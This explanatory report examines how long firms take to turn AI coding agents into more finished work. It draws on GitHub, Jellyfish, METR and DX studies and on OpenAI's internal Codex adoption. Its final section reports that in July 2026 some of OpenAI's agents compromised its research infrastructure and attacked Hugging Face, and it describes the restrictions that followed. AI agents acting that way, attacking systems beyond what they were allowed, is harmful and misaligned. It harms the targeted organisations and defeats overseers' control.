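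The ceiling of 26 percent depends on people's effort staying fixed. If the company doubled its reviewing capacity as well as its code, its output would double. To increase reviewing capacity, it could move people from writing to reviewing, let agents do some of the reviewing, or decide that some changes need no human review. Demirer and colleagues held effort fixed to keep the mathematics manageable, but they note that developers would adjust in practice. Their formula therefore describes a company that uses the tools widely but hasn't yet reorganized its work. The main limitation of their data is that they don't show how much of the gap between code and releases a reorganization would close.

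### Longer reviews and unfinished work

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. The data cover 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026, and include code, calendars, and the tickets that companies use to assign work and mark it finished. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton used these differences in timing to compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all.

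After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. These figures are much lower than those from GitHub, probably because they average over everyone at a firm, including engineers who rarely used the tools. The numbers of finished tickets and projects rose slightly, but the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. The true effect on output could still be as much as 12 percent. Chen and Stratton also checked whether engineers had moved on to harder tickets. They predicted how long each ticket would take an engineer and found no change in the average predicted time.

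The delay was in code review. Once firms had agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. If a firm gets 23 percent more pull requests and each takes, say, 20 percent longer to review, its reviewing work grows by 48 percent. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the number of engineers or other staff, so firms had apparently not hired people to do the extra work.

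Jellyfish, commenting on an earlier version of the study, suggests two other reasons for the weak effect on output. Engineers may have spent the time they saved improving tests and repairing old code. Cautious companies may also have used AI mostly on minor bugs rather than on features that customers cared about. In either case, output would grow later, once the improvements began to help or managers became less cautious.

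DORA's findings are similar. According to Sev's summary of the 2025 survey, teams that used AI more delivered more changes but had less stable software. In *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk on the survey, Harvey (2026) said that AI makes good engineering organizations better and bad ones worse, and named code review as a bottleneck. A team with thorough automated tests can check additional code with little effort, but a team that tests by hand has the same problem as DORA's half-automated teams of 2018.

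A DevOps Paradox podcast episode, *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), reports that DORA expects a dip in the first one to three months of using AI tools. *AI-Native Engineering* reports that in DORA's model, a 500-person organization recovers its investment in eight months. These figures are planning assumptions, not measured lags.

Better evidence on timing comes from CircleCI, which sells automated building and testing. Its *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) analyzed more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. Early in the year, AI had caused a surge of oversized changes and broken builds among CircleCI's customers. Nine months later, builds were failing less often and teams were repairing them sooner, but most teams still weren't delivering software any faster. Automated runs on unfinished changes had increased by 40 percent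 since the first quarter. Engineers had apparently fixed much of the technical trouble within a year, while the backlog of changes to review and combine kept growing.

### METR's trials

Much of the early skepticism about AI coding tools came from a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When developers could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19 percent longer with AI than without (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The result is now dated because agents have improved greatly since then.

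METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the original developers and by 4 percent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9 percent slowdown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 25 percent for the developer who gained most.

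Becker and colleagues think the true gains were larger, because the developers who relied most on AI avoided the trial. The trial had become less reliable partly because its participants now used AI so widely. Some developers wouldn't take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one said he avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI less attractive. People who ran several agents at once found it hard to record how long each task took.

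In November 2026, METR piloted a design that avoids these problems by giving everyone the same task. Participants in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing AI model further. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't measure the benefit of using AI over working without it. But it suggests that people can benefit a lot from a better model on a self-contained task without first reorganizing anything.

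Survey estimates are higher. *AI-Native Engineering* reports that respondents to a METR survey in May 2026 typically thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Developers judge their own speed poorly, and those in the 2025 trial had expected AI to save them time. Still, the gap between the reported gains in speed and value resembles the one between code and releases.

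### How long it takes to learn the tools

The developers in METR's first trial may have been slow because they were still learning, which would put them in the dip of a J-curve. Becker (2025), in *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, a recorded talk and discussion, considered this explanation plausible but doubted that it accounted for the whole gap between expectations and results. Grouping the developers by their earlier experience with AI made little difference. The group with more than 50 hours of Cursor use did work somewhat faster with AI, but most of that gain would have disappeared if METR had included one developer who had logged 140 hours in time-tracking software but cautiously reported 50. With so few people, the data can't rule out a learning curve.

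During the same discussion, an audience member recalled a presentation by Meta that measured human effort per pull request. Effort had apparently risen after engineers adopted AI tools, then fallen below its earlier level. The audience member couldn't remember whether the transition took three months or six. Meta doesn't seem to have published the figures, so this recollection is the only basis for its reported J-curve. If confirmed, the figures would be valuable because Meta measured effort before and after adoption, which would show directly how long the productivity dip lasted. They would still show only how long it took before pull requests required less effort, and the firms Chen and Stratton studied produced more pull requests without clearly finishing more projects.

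Developers' own reports also suggest that learning takes months. DX, which sells tools for measuring developer productivity, studied more than 500 companies between May 2025 and April 2026. *The AI efficiency plateau*, by DX, reports that about 70 percent of the developers who reached savings of at least six hours a week did so in less than two quarters. Two-thirds of everyone who reached that level later reported saving less.

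Atlassian, which makes project management software, found a similar fall. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68 to 26 percent in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

The tools are unlikely to have become less useful while the models were improving so quickly. DX suggests that developers get used to AI and start comparing this quarter with the last one instead of with the time before they had it. They may also have automated their easy work first, or lost the time they saved to slower reviews. Whatever the reason, self-reported hours saved can show that people learned a tool quickly, but they are a bad guide to when a company finished adjusting. DX estimated that AI had a modest effect on pull requests, with a rise of 7.8 percent at the median organization.

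### Whether technology companies adjust faster

Almost everyone in these studies is a programmer, so the studies can't show whether technical companies adjust faster than others. Yu, Fleming and colleagues compared technical companies with others in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026). They used an AI model to read the annual reports of 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and score each company's use of AI from 1 (none) to 5 (deeply integrated into the business). They then related changes in a company's score to changes in its profits.

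Technology companies were far ahead in adoption. In 2025, 70 percent of software and services companies had the top score, while no bank or insurer did. Profit patterns also differed between the two groups. DX's *Who leads in AI adoption* made a similar comparison using data from 56,733 developers between March and September 2025.

| Measure | Source | Outside technology | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|
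| Profit margin at the pilot stage | Yu and colleagues | 2.7 points lower than with no AI | 2.7 points higher |
| Profit margin with deep integration | Yu and colleagues | 12.6 points higher | 5 points higher |
| Revenue per employee | Yu and colleagues | No clear link to AI | No clear link to AI |
| Hours saved per developer | DX | More | Fewer |
| Pull requests merged per developer | DX | Fewer | More |

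Profits follow a J-curve at companies outside technology, but not at technology companies. This could mean that technology companies avoided the dip because they had already made the complementary investment, for example in data systems and skilled staff. *Does Artificial Intelligence benefit UK businesses?* (Hainsworth, 2023) describes an older British study of more than 2,000 large firms between 2015 and 2018, which similarly found a J-curve among the less digital firms when they adopted digital technology.

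The dip, however, is no longer statistically significant once Yu and colleagues allow for events that affected a whole sector in a given year. The large gain from deep integration remains, but it is based on only 19 companies outside technology. Yu and colleagues stress that all these figures are correlations, and that profitable companies may simply be better able to afford AI.

The J-curve also can't measure an adjustment lag, because its horizontal axis shows stages of adoption rather than months or years. A company that has spent one year at the pilot stage could appear at the same point as one that has spent five. The scores cover every kind of AI, including AI in the products a company sells. Meta's top score, for example, rests partly on systems that choose what its users see. A software company can therefore score 5 without having changed how its own engineers work.

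DX's results seem to contradict the idea that technical firms adjust faster. Traditional enterprises, such as banks, manufacturers and health companies, had a larger share of developers using AI than big technology companies did, and their developers saved more time. The difference in time saved was small among daily users, but about an hour a week among those who used AI weekly or monthly. DX attributes these results to the careful, planned rollouts that regulated companies tend to require.

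A reader commenting on the article points out a likely bias. A slow-moving company that buys DX's product is probably already running an organized program to improve its engineering, so it may not be typical of traditional enterprises.

DX also found that technology companies merged more pull requests per developer, as they had before AI. This doesn't show which group improved more, because a company that starts far behind can gain more from a tool and still be behind.

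These results can all be true, because hours saved, pull requests and profit measure different things. At a hypothetical bank, for example, each developer merges two pull requests a week. An agent saves each developer five hours, largely because their old tools were clumsy. But every change still waits three weeks for approval, so customers get no more than before, and the cost of agents and training slightly lowers the bank's profit.

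At an imaginary technology company, developers merge four pull requests a week and save only four hours, because their tools were already good. Like the bank's developers, they are waiting for reviewers, but the company's profit still rises because sales of its main product are growing fast. The bank saves more hours but merges fewer pull requests, and its profit dips. Neither company has reorganized its work yet.

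Even a serious dip in engineers' output would not show up in the technology company's profits. This would be a bigger problem at a frontier lab, where revenue can multiply within a year because customers want its models, regardless of how well its own staff have adjusted to using them.

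## OpenAI employees and outside customers using the same agent

OpenAI's staff and its customers have used the same coding agent, Codex, since the spring of 2025, which allows a more direct comparison than any of the historical cases. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records up to June 11, 2026 to compare three groups: individual users on free or personal plans, organizational users on business or enterprise accounts at other companies, and OpenAI's own workforce.

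For each group, Johnston and colleagues measured how many people used Codex and how much of the group's AI output came from Codex rather than ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. They counted output in tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes. ChatGPT use is a proxy for asking questions and Codex use for handing over tasks. These proxies are rough because Codex used no outside tool in about 40 percent of its exchanges, while ChatGPT used one in 22 percent.

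### The size of the gap

| Measure, June 2026 | OpenAI workers | Organizational users | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past four weeks | Almost all | 17.3% | Under 1% |
| Codex's share of the group's output tokens | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex's share for the average engineer | 99% | 26.8% | – |
| Codex's share for the average legal worker | Over 85% | 1.9% | – |

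The figures for OpenAI's engineers and lawyers come from a company article, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

The gap looks much smaller in tokens than in people, because the customers who use Codex use it heavily. At outside organizations, each Codex user got about ten times as many tokens from Codex as the average active user got from ChatGPT:

$$\frac{63.3 / 17.3}{36.7 / 100} \approx 10$$

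A few heavy users can therefore make a company look as if it has switched to agents. Suppose seven of a company's ten engineers each get 10,000 tokens a month from ChatGPT, and the other three each get 200,000 from Codex. Codex then produces 90 percent of the engineers' tokens, but its average share per engineer is only 30 percent, and the average is the better guide to general use. The real figures for outside engineers are similar, at 88.3 percent of all their tokens and an average of 26.8 percent per engineer.

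Comparing people in similar jobs matters too, since OpenAI presumably employs more engineers than a typical customer does. The gap remains large within each job. OpenAI's lawyers even rely on Codex far more than its customers' engineers do, which is hard to explain by technical skill. (Johnston and colleagues classified outside workers by job title alone, so some of the "engineers" may not write software.)

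### When OpenAI's departments switched

The first version of Codex, released in April 2025, worked only from a command line, where users type instructions. On May 16, business and enterprise customers got a cloud version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025). OpenAI's technical teams were already using it every day, so they had a head start.

Later dates come from Johnston and colleagues, The Next Web's news article *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*, and OpenAI's own articles, including *Codex is now generally available* (2025).

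| Date | Codex use inside OpenAI | Months since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Technical teams use it daily | 1 |
| July 2025 | Just over half of engineers use it | 3 |
| August 2025 | About 40% of all staff use it, for under 10% of the average worker's tokens | 4 |
| October 2025 | Nearly all engineers use it | 6 |
| December 2025 | It produces most of the average engineer's tokens | 8 |
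| About April 2026 | It produces most of the average worker's tokens in legal, finance and recruiting | 12 |
| June 2026 | It produces over 90% of the average worker's tokens in almost all departments | 14 |

OpenAI's engineers reached general use of the agent in about three to eight months, depending on whether general use means that half of them used it, that nearly all of them did, or that it accounted for most of their tokens. The rest of the company took about a year. Netflix took longer to reach general use of the cloud, but it had to migrate its software first.

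Outside customers adopted Codex much more slowly than OpenAI's staff. In August 2025, about 40 percent of OpenAI's staff used it, while the share at outside organizations was just above zero, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). Ten months later the outside share was 17 percent, less than half of OpenAI's earlier level. On this measure customers were more than ten months behind, which is probably much longer than the head start OpenAI's staff had.

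Inside OpenAI, engineers reached majority use of Codex about four months before lawyers and recruiters, but the lawyers and recruiters switched faster once they started. They hardly used Codex in January 2026, yet it produced about 20 percent of their tokens by early April and about 75 percent a month later. Technical skill seems to have affected when people started more than how quickly they switched.

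The lawyers also had an easier tool to learn. OpenAI launched a desktop app for Codex in February 2026, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), and the legal department reached majority use only about two months later. OpenAI was also running training sessions and regularly collecting feedback from staff then. The engineers had already had months to work out what the agent was good for.

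Lawyers outside OpenAI had access to the same app. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the number of them using Codex each week grew 108-fold after February, compared with fivefold for engineers. Yet Codex produced only 1.9 percent of the average outside lawyer's tokens in June. A better tool helps explain why lawyers at OpenAI and elsewhere began using Codex in 2026, but it can't explain why only OpenAI's lawyers switched to it almost completely.

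### Differences among customers

OpenAI's customers vary so much that an average describes few of them well. *Enterprise signals* ranks them each month by output tokens per active user and compares the top tenth with the middle tenth. The top tenth generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as the middle tenth in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many by June.

An earlier edition, OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, found that firms at the 95th percentile used 3.5 times as many tokens per worker as typical firms and sent 16 times as many Codex messages per worker. Sending more messages accounted for only 36 percent of the gap in tokens, so most of it came from more output per message.

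Some gap is inevitable because OpenAI compares firms on the same measure it uses to rank them. The firms in the top tenth can also change from month to month, so the rising ratio doesn't prove that any one firm kept pulling ahead.

The gap was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times. Typical firms used similar numbers of tokens whatever their industry. The typical technology company was not well ahead of the typical manufacturer, which suggests that having technical staff isn't enough to make a company use AI heavily.

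*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares US public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, with those that didn't. The median buyer had 2,934 employees, and the median non-buyer had 424. Buyers had also spent more per employee in earlier years on research and on selling, general and administrative costs, which economists use as a rough measure of investment in the organization itself.

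This fits the idea that past complementary investment makes a new tool easier to adopt. However, the link with administrative spending lost statistical significance when Chatterji and colleagues left out technology and other research-heavy industries. Among buyers, larger companies used the product less per employee, which partly supports the argument that being small helps.

Their evidence on timing makes the lag harder to measure. Use accelerated in early 2026 at all customers, whether they had bought the product two years or a few months earlier. If experience with the product were the main cause, long-standing customers should have sped up first, so better models or features are a more likely explanation. Most of this use was ChatGPT, which makes it only indirect evidence about agents, but OpenAI's own lawyers and recruiters switched to Codex at around the same time. They probably seemed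 to lag partly because they were waiting for a better tool, as the mill owner in 1895 waited for cheaper electricity.

### Why OpenAI's lead may overstate its speed

Johnston and colleagues call OpenAI an "unusually favorable environment" for agents. Its staff know the models well, can use them without limit, and share what they learn. Its managers also want them to use agents. The researchers present OpenAI as a preview of what happens when there are few obstacles, and acknowledge that most companies are different.

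Johnston and colleagues argue that if a model's capability alone determined adoption, people would use it similarly wherever they had access to it. The large differences between OpenAI employees and outside customers therefore show that the setting matters. But OpenAI has every advantage at once, including unlimited free use of agents, training and enthusiastic managers, so the comparison can't show which matters most. A printer company with the same advantages might switch quickly too.

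Cost especially complicates the comparison. A customer that pays for its usage has a reason to reserve agents for the tasks where they save the most money. It might already get most of the benefit worth paying for, even though it uses far fewer tokens than OpenAI.

OpenAI also can't see its customers' use of rival agents. *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) cites data from the expense-management company Ramp showing that Anthropic had more than 60 percent of business AI chatbot invoices in February and OpenAI about 35 percent. An engineer who writes code with Claude Code and occasionally asks ChatGPT a question appears in OpenAI's records as someone who hasn't switched to agents. If half of the engineers at OpenAI's customers worked this way, about three-quarters of the engineers there could be using agents, rather than the roughly one-quarter counted in OpenAI's records.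 OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters would still be far ahead, unless many of their outside counterparts also use rival agents.

The Next Web objects that OpenAI sells the product whose success it is measuring, and that the paper doesn't address whether the company encourages its employees to use Codex. The second objection is partly mistaken, because Johnston and colleagues describe an internal effort to spread Codex, including the training sessions, though they don't say how strongly managers pressed people to take part. Staff may also use Codex partly to find its faults before customers do, which an ordinary company has no reason to do.

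The June figures are already dated. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its business with companies doubled in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026). Customers probably use Codex more now, though the growth could have come entirely from new customers, without existing ones changing how they work.

### Several agents at once

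A person can replace a chatbot with an agent and otherwise work as before. Running several agents at once requires more change, because someone has to divide up the work, check on each agent and combine the results. Johnston and colleagues counted agents as simultaneous if their work in separate conversations overlapped for at least 30 seconds. In one week of June 2026, 67.4 percent of organizational users and 63.9 percent of individual users never ran two agents at once. At OpenAI, 10.7 percent never did, and 28.6 percent ran five or more at once at some point.

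This difference is more striking because the outside figures cover only the minority who had taken up Codex, while OpenAI's cover nearly its whole staff, including any reluctant users. But the exact numbers depend on definitions. In the same month, OpenAI told Axios that more than 60 percent of Codex users ran several tasks at once at some point during the day, which is hard to reconcile with the paper unless OpenAI counted tasks or users differently.

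OpenAI's staff were also far more likely than outside customers to use skills, which are reusable instructions for a recurring task. For example, a team can write down how it prepares a monthly report so that an agent can follow the same steps. Writing such instructions is a small complementary investment. In one week, 96.2 percent of Codex users at OpenAI used at least one skill, compared with 30.4 percent of users at outside organizations and 25.7 percent of individual users. Some skills come with Codex, so these shares overstate how many people had adapted the agent to their own work.

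Plugins, which package skills with connections to other software, were more common at OpenAI than among even its heaviest customers. Each week, 95 percent of OpenAI employees used one, compared with 21 percent of active users at the top tenth of firms and 9 percent at typical firms.

Outside users also changed how they used Codex. Johnston and colleagues had an AI model estimate how long individual users' requests would take an experienced person. The share of users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent in May 2026. The estimates are rough, and the models improved over that period, but the people who adopted Codex clearly learned quickly to give it larger tasks.

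According to Johnston and colleagues, new ways of working may spread faster with agents than they did with electric motors, because people can experiment without rebuilding a factory. By October 2025, six months after Codex was first released, OpenAI had begun to change how it reviews code, with Codex automatically reviewing almost every pull request. Review is also where extra code gets stuck at many ordinary companies, although OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how much human reviewing remained.

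In June 2026, OpenAI was still changing how it worked. On June 11, the median employee had agents running for a combined 2.5 hours. The heaviest 1 percent of users averaged at least 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock, and that average had risen nearly 88 percent since early April. We can therefore plausibly date the start of OpenAI's lag in reorganizing its work, but not the end. The records also don't show whether the company changed its teams, approvals or release schedules, and Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't fully capture such changes.

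### Tokens and finished work

Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median OpenAI worker's monthly output tokens rose 13-fold in the legal department, 27-fold in engineering, 32-fold in customer support and 56-fold in research. Probably none of these departments did that much more work. Suppose a lawyer used to paste a clause into ChatGPT and get 500 tokens of advice. An agent that reads the whole contract, compares it with earlier ones and redrafts the clause might generate 6,500 tokens, 13 times as many. The lawyer might save an hour or spend it checking the draft. OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value in *Enterprise signals*.

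OpenAI announced in October 2025 that its engineers were merging 70 percent more pull requests a week, which is the closest thing to a measure of output. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't say what period it was comparing against or how much of the increase came from Codex. Among the GitHub developers that Demirer and colleagues studied, releases rose far less than pull requests, so a 70 percent rise in pull requests could leave the amount of finished software almost unchanged.

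Dating the last stage of OpenAI's lag would require a record of what its teams finished before and after adopting Codex, and how long each project took.

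## OpenAI's research staff in 2026

Research had the steepest growth in token use of the OpenAI departments just described. OpenAI has published two reports on how its researchers work with agents, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 6, 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026). The reports cover experiments and code as well as tokens, so they are also relevant to the later stages of adjustment. The September report uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build its computing infrastructure.

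### Agent use from January to November

Nearly all of OpenAI's engineers had tried Codex by October 2025, but in January 2026 the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher worked with them every day and used more than $600 of AI a day at the API prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Over 250 working days, that would come to more than $150,000. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day.

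Until June, the research organization's agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At eight hours per workday, that is about 25 hours of agent time per person per workday, or one agent running around the clock. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports a later figure of 5.7, which is equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock.

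As with tokens, a few heavy users can raise an average like this. An agent-workday also isn't the same as a person's day of work, because an agent might finish that much work in ten minutes or run all night on a bad idea.

Use then grew even faster. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, fitted trends that allow the growth rate to change partway through and found that use had recently been doubling about once a month. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, estimated from the November charts that use had risen about 900 percent since July. That is a tenfold rise in about four months, a little slower than doubling every month, so the two estimates roughly agree. By November, top users were spending up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

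Codex came out in April 2025, so the median researcher took at most 16 months to start using agents heavily every day. That isn't especially quick for a group with free access to the tool and colleagues who built it. But like the company's lawyers, the researchers were probably waiting in part for a better tool. The programmer Willison (2026) said that agentic engineering took off at OpenAI in 2026, as it did for almost everyone else. The researchers took less than eight months if we count from January 2026.

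### Fewer questions for human colleagues

OpenAI's best evidence that work was reorganized comes from technical support. Several teams used to hold office hours, where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions to spend the time improving its systems. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. OpenAI knew of no other human-run support channel where researchers were asking those questions instead.

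When a team cancels its office hours, some members' work changes. That is better evidence of adjustment than a rise in token use, which can happen without changing anyone's job. OpenAI calls the reports about office hours anecdotal, though, and gives no figure for the time saved. Asking a colleague about a bug can also lead to a useful conversation about the experiment, which wouldn't happen if an agent fixed the bug first.

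More researchers were also running four or more agents at once. The count includes subagents, which an agent launches to handle parts of its task, so a researcher who made one large request could appear to be managing four agents. The increase therefore probably overstates how many researchers had learned to divide their work among several agents.

The kind of work researchers gave to agents also changed. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI. The scheme divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building and running it, analyzing the results, and communicating them. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs.

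High-level planning remained a very small share of the output. Token counts understate planning, since a decision to drop a project fits in one sentence and a set of tests can run to thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. By Narayanan's test of whether companies hand AI authority over broad areas, the research organization had changed much less than its token use suggests.

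### Tasks that agents couldn't finish alone

In its September report, OpenAI said it had met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by that month. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

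The November report estimated how often agents finished without any such help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large improvements for seven months. A researcher who gave agents four of the shorter tasks in March would have had to rescue or redo about three of them, compared with about two in October. That saves time, but the researcher still can't leave the agents unattended. At the October rate, someone running 20 agents would have about 11 tasks to rescue or redo.

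OpenAI's method could bias the estimates in either direction. In the September report, an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Agents probably do better on tasks with clear outcomes, so the success rates may be too high for research in general. But researchers give agents harder work as their trust in them grows. If the typical four-hour task was harder in October than in March, the agents improved more than the table shows.

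Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Suppose a team spends 20 hours a week on each type of work. If people spend no time on tasks where agents succeed and the full time on tasks where they fail, monitoring would take them about 4 hours and serving code 15. The team would do the same work in 19 hours instead of 40. Serving code would take more than three-quarters of that time, and perfect monitoring by agents would save only about 4 more hours.

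OpenAI expects that in its own research, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of people's effort and become the main bottlenecks. Researchers who seem fully adjusted to using agents could then spend most of their week on work that agents do badly.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the November data to argue that forecasters expect too much of agents. He compares the length of tasks that agents complete reliably inside OpenAI with an estimate extrapolated from benchmarks. According to that estimate, the best models of September 1 could complete tasks that take a person 26.7 hours with 80 percent reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would make that figure about 12 minutes. He adds that the internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

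Naam attributes the gap mainly to real work being messier than benchmarks. Part of the gap could be an adjustment lag, because an agent's success on a real task depends on whether somebody has documented the system, written tests and given the agent the right permissions. A benchmark's designers do this in advance. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, which would make 80 percent reliability a harsh standard. The data don't separate these explanations, but they suggest that benchmarks are a poor guide to how much OpenAI could gain from its current agents by reorganizing.

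### Code, experiments and capability

OpenAI lists three outputs in its November report: lines of code changed, research experiments, and a capability index. Lines of code grew the most. Grendel1209 read the charts as showing about an eightfold increase in lines per contributor, but doubted that productivity had risen as much. Experiments per researcher had almost leveled off.

In September, OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter had risen through 2026 and that August was the highest month since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with the spread of Codex, but also with a large increase in computing power. If a lab has 1,000 chips and each experiment occupies ten of them for a day, its researchers can run at most 100 experiments a day, however fast they write the code. With 2,000 chips, they could run 200, even without agents.

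This pattern of much more code but few extra experiments resembles what Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub, where code grew far more than releases. In their model, the cause is a fixed amount of human effort at a later stage. At OpenAI, the fixed resource could be computing power or people's time for deciding what to test.

Research can still speed up if the number of experiments stays level. Agents might catch a bug before it ruins a run, or analyze the results more thoroughly, so that researchers learn more from each experiment. OpenAI said in September that many of its staff felt agents were meaningfully accelerating research. It also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with measures such as the amount of code and the number of experiments.

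A capability index comes closer to measuring a lab's final output, because it combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI named its index, the OpenAI ECI, after the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates for models from many companies. Epoch AI found that the best models on its public index had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning, or "thinking", models. Models without reasoning had gained 6 points a year.

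nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that the acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. The company's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 and has been about constant since then. Coding agents weren't yet good enough to have caused the doubling, and the trend didn't bend upward again when they became good. That counts against a large effect from OpenAI's agents.

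Agents could have sped up progress slightly, or only recently, without a detectable change in the index. Their working time at OpenAI overtook that of humans only in about June 2026. At its usual rate of 14 points a year, the index would rise about 6 points between June and mid-November. If agents had made progress 20 percent faster, it would have risen 7. That one-point difference would be undetectable, because the 90 percent confidence interval for a single model can be 5 points wide. Even doubling the rate of progress would add only 6 points, and only if researchers had already turned all the extra progress into a finished model.

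METR (2026) calls capability trends a lagging measure because improvements appear only once a model has them. It adds that one must separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and computing power. A straight trend line could hide growing help from agents if each additional point was getting harder to achieve.

OpenAI's research staff had therefore started to reorganize their work by mid-2026, but the published figures don't establish when final output rose or by how much.

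### The security restrictions of July and August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that some of its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The restrictions that followed show how quickly the research organization could adapt when it had no choice. Everyone had to change at once, whereas with a new tool each team decides when to change its habits.

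On July 20, OpenAI shut down its container service, which provides isolated environments where models act during training. It then restored the service with significant additional restrictions. Much of the affected work was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. The computing power used for this training fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows around the restrictions. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

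On August 7, the company added further restrictions after preliminary evidence that Astra, a new class of model, might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks. Researchers could run Astra only in higher-security environments. In the following week, computing power allocated to Astra fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the loss.

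Those three percentages are enough to work out Astra's share. If *A* is Astra's allocation before the restrictions and *B* is everything else, then

$$0.172\,B = 0.85 \times 0.592\,A, \qquad \text{so} \quad B \approx 2.9\,A$$

In the workloads that OpenAI analyzed, Astra used about 25 of every 100 chips. That number fell to a little over 10, while the number used by other models rose from about 75 to a little over 87, so the total dropped by only about 2 percent. OpenAI's researchers had found other uses for nearly all the idle chips within a week.

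Moving the chips was fast, but it is much easier than rebuilding a workflow. An experiment on an older model may also teach researchers less about Astra than the one they had planned. The allocation figures measure how busy the chips were, not how useful the substitute experiments were.

The August record for experiments also does not show that research was unharmed, because OpenAI counted experiments per active experimenter, which leaves out anyone who ran none. If 100 people each run ten experiments a month and the restrictions stop 20 of those people from running any, the average for the other 80 is still ten, but the total falls by a fifth.

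The rebuilding took longer, and OpenAI's September report gave no date by which training had fully recovered. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power in Astra experiments went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures. The August restrictions then cut Astra's allocation again, before anyone could have seen a clean recovery from the first restrictions. Together, the test runs and the August cut disrupted ordinary research on Astra for at least three and a half weeks.

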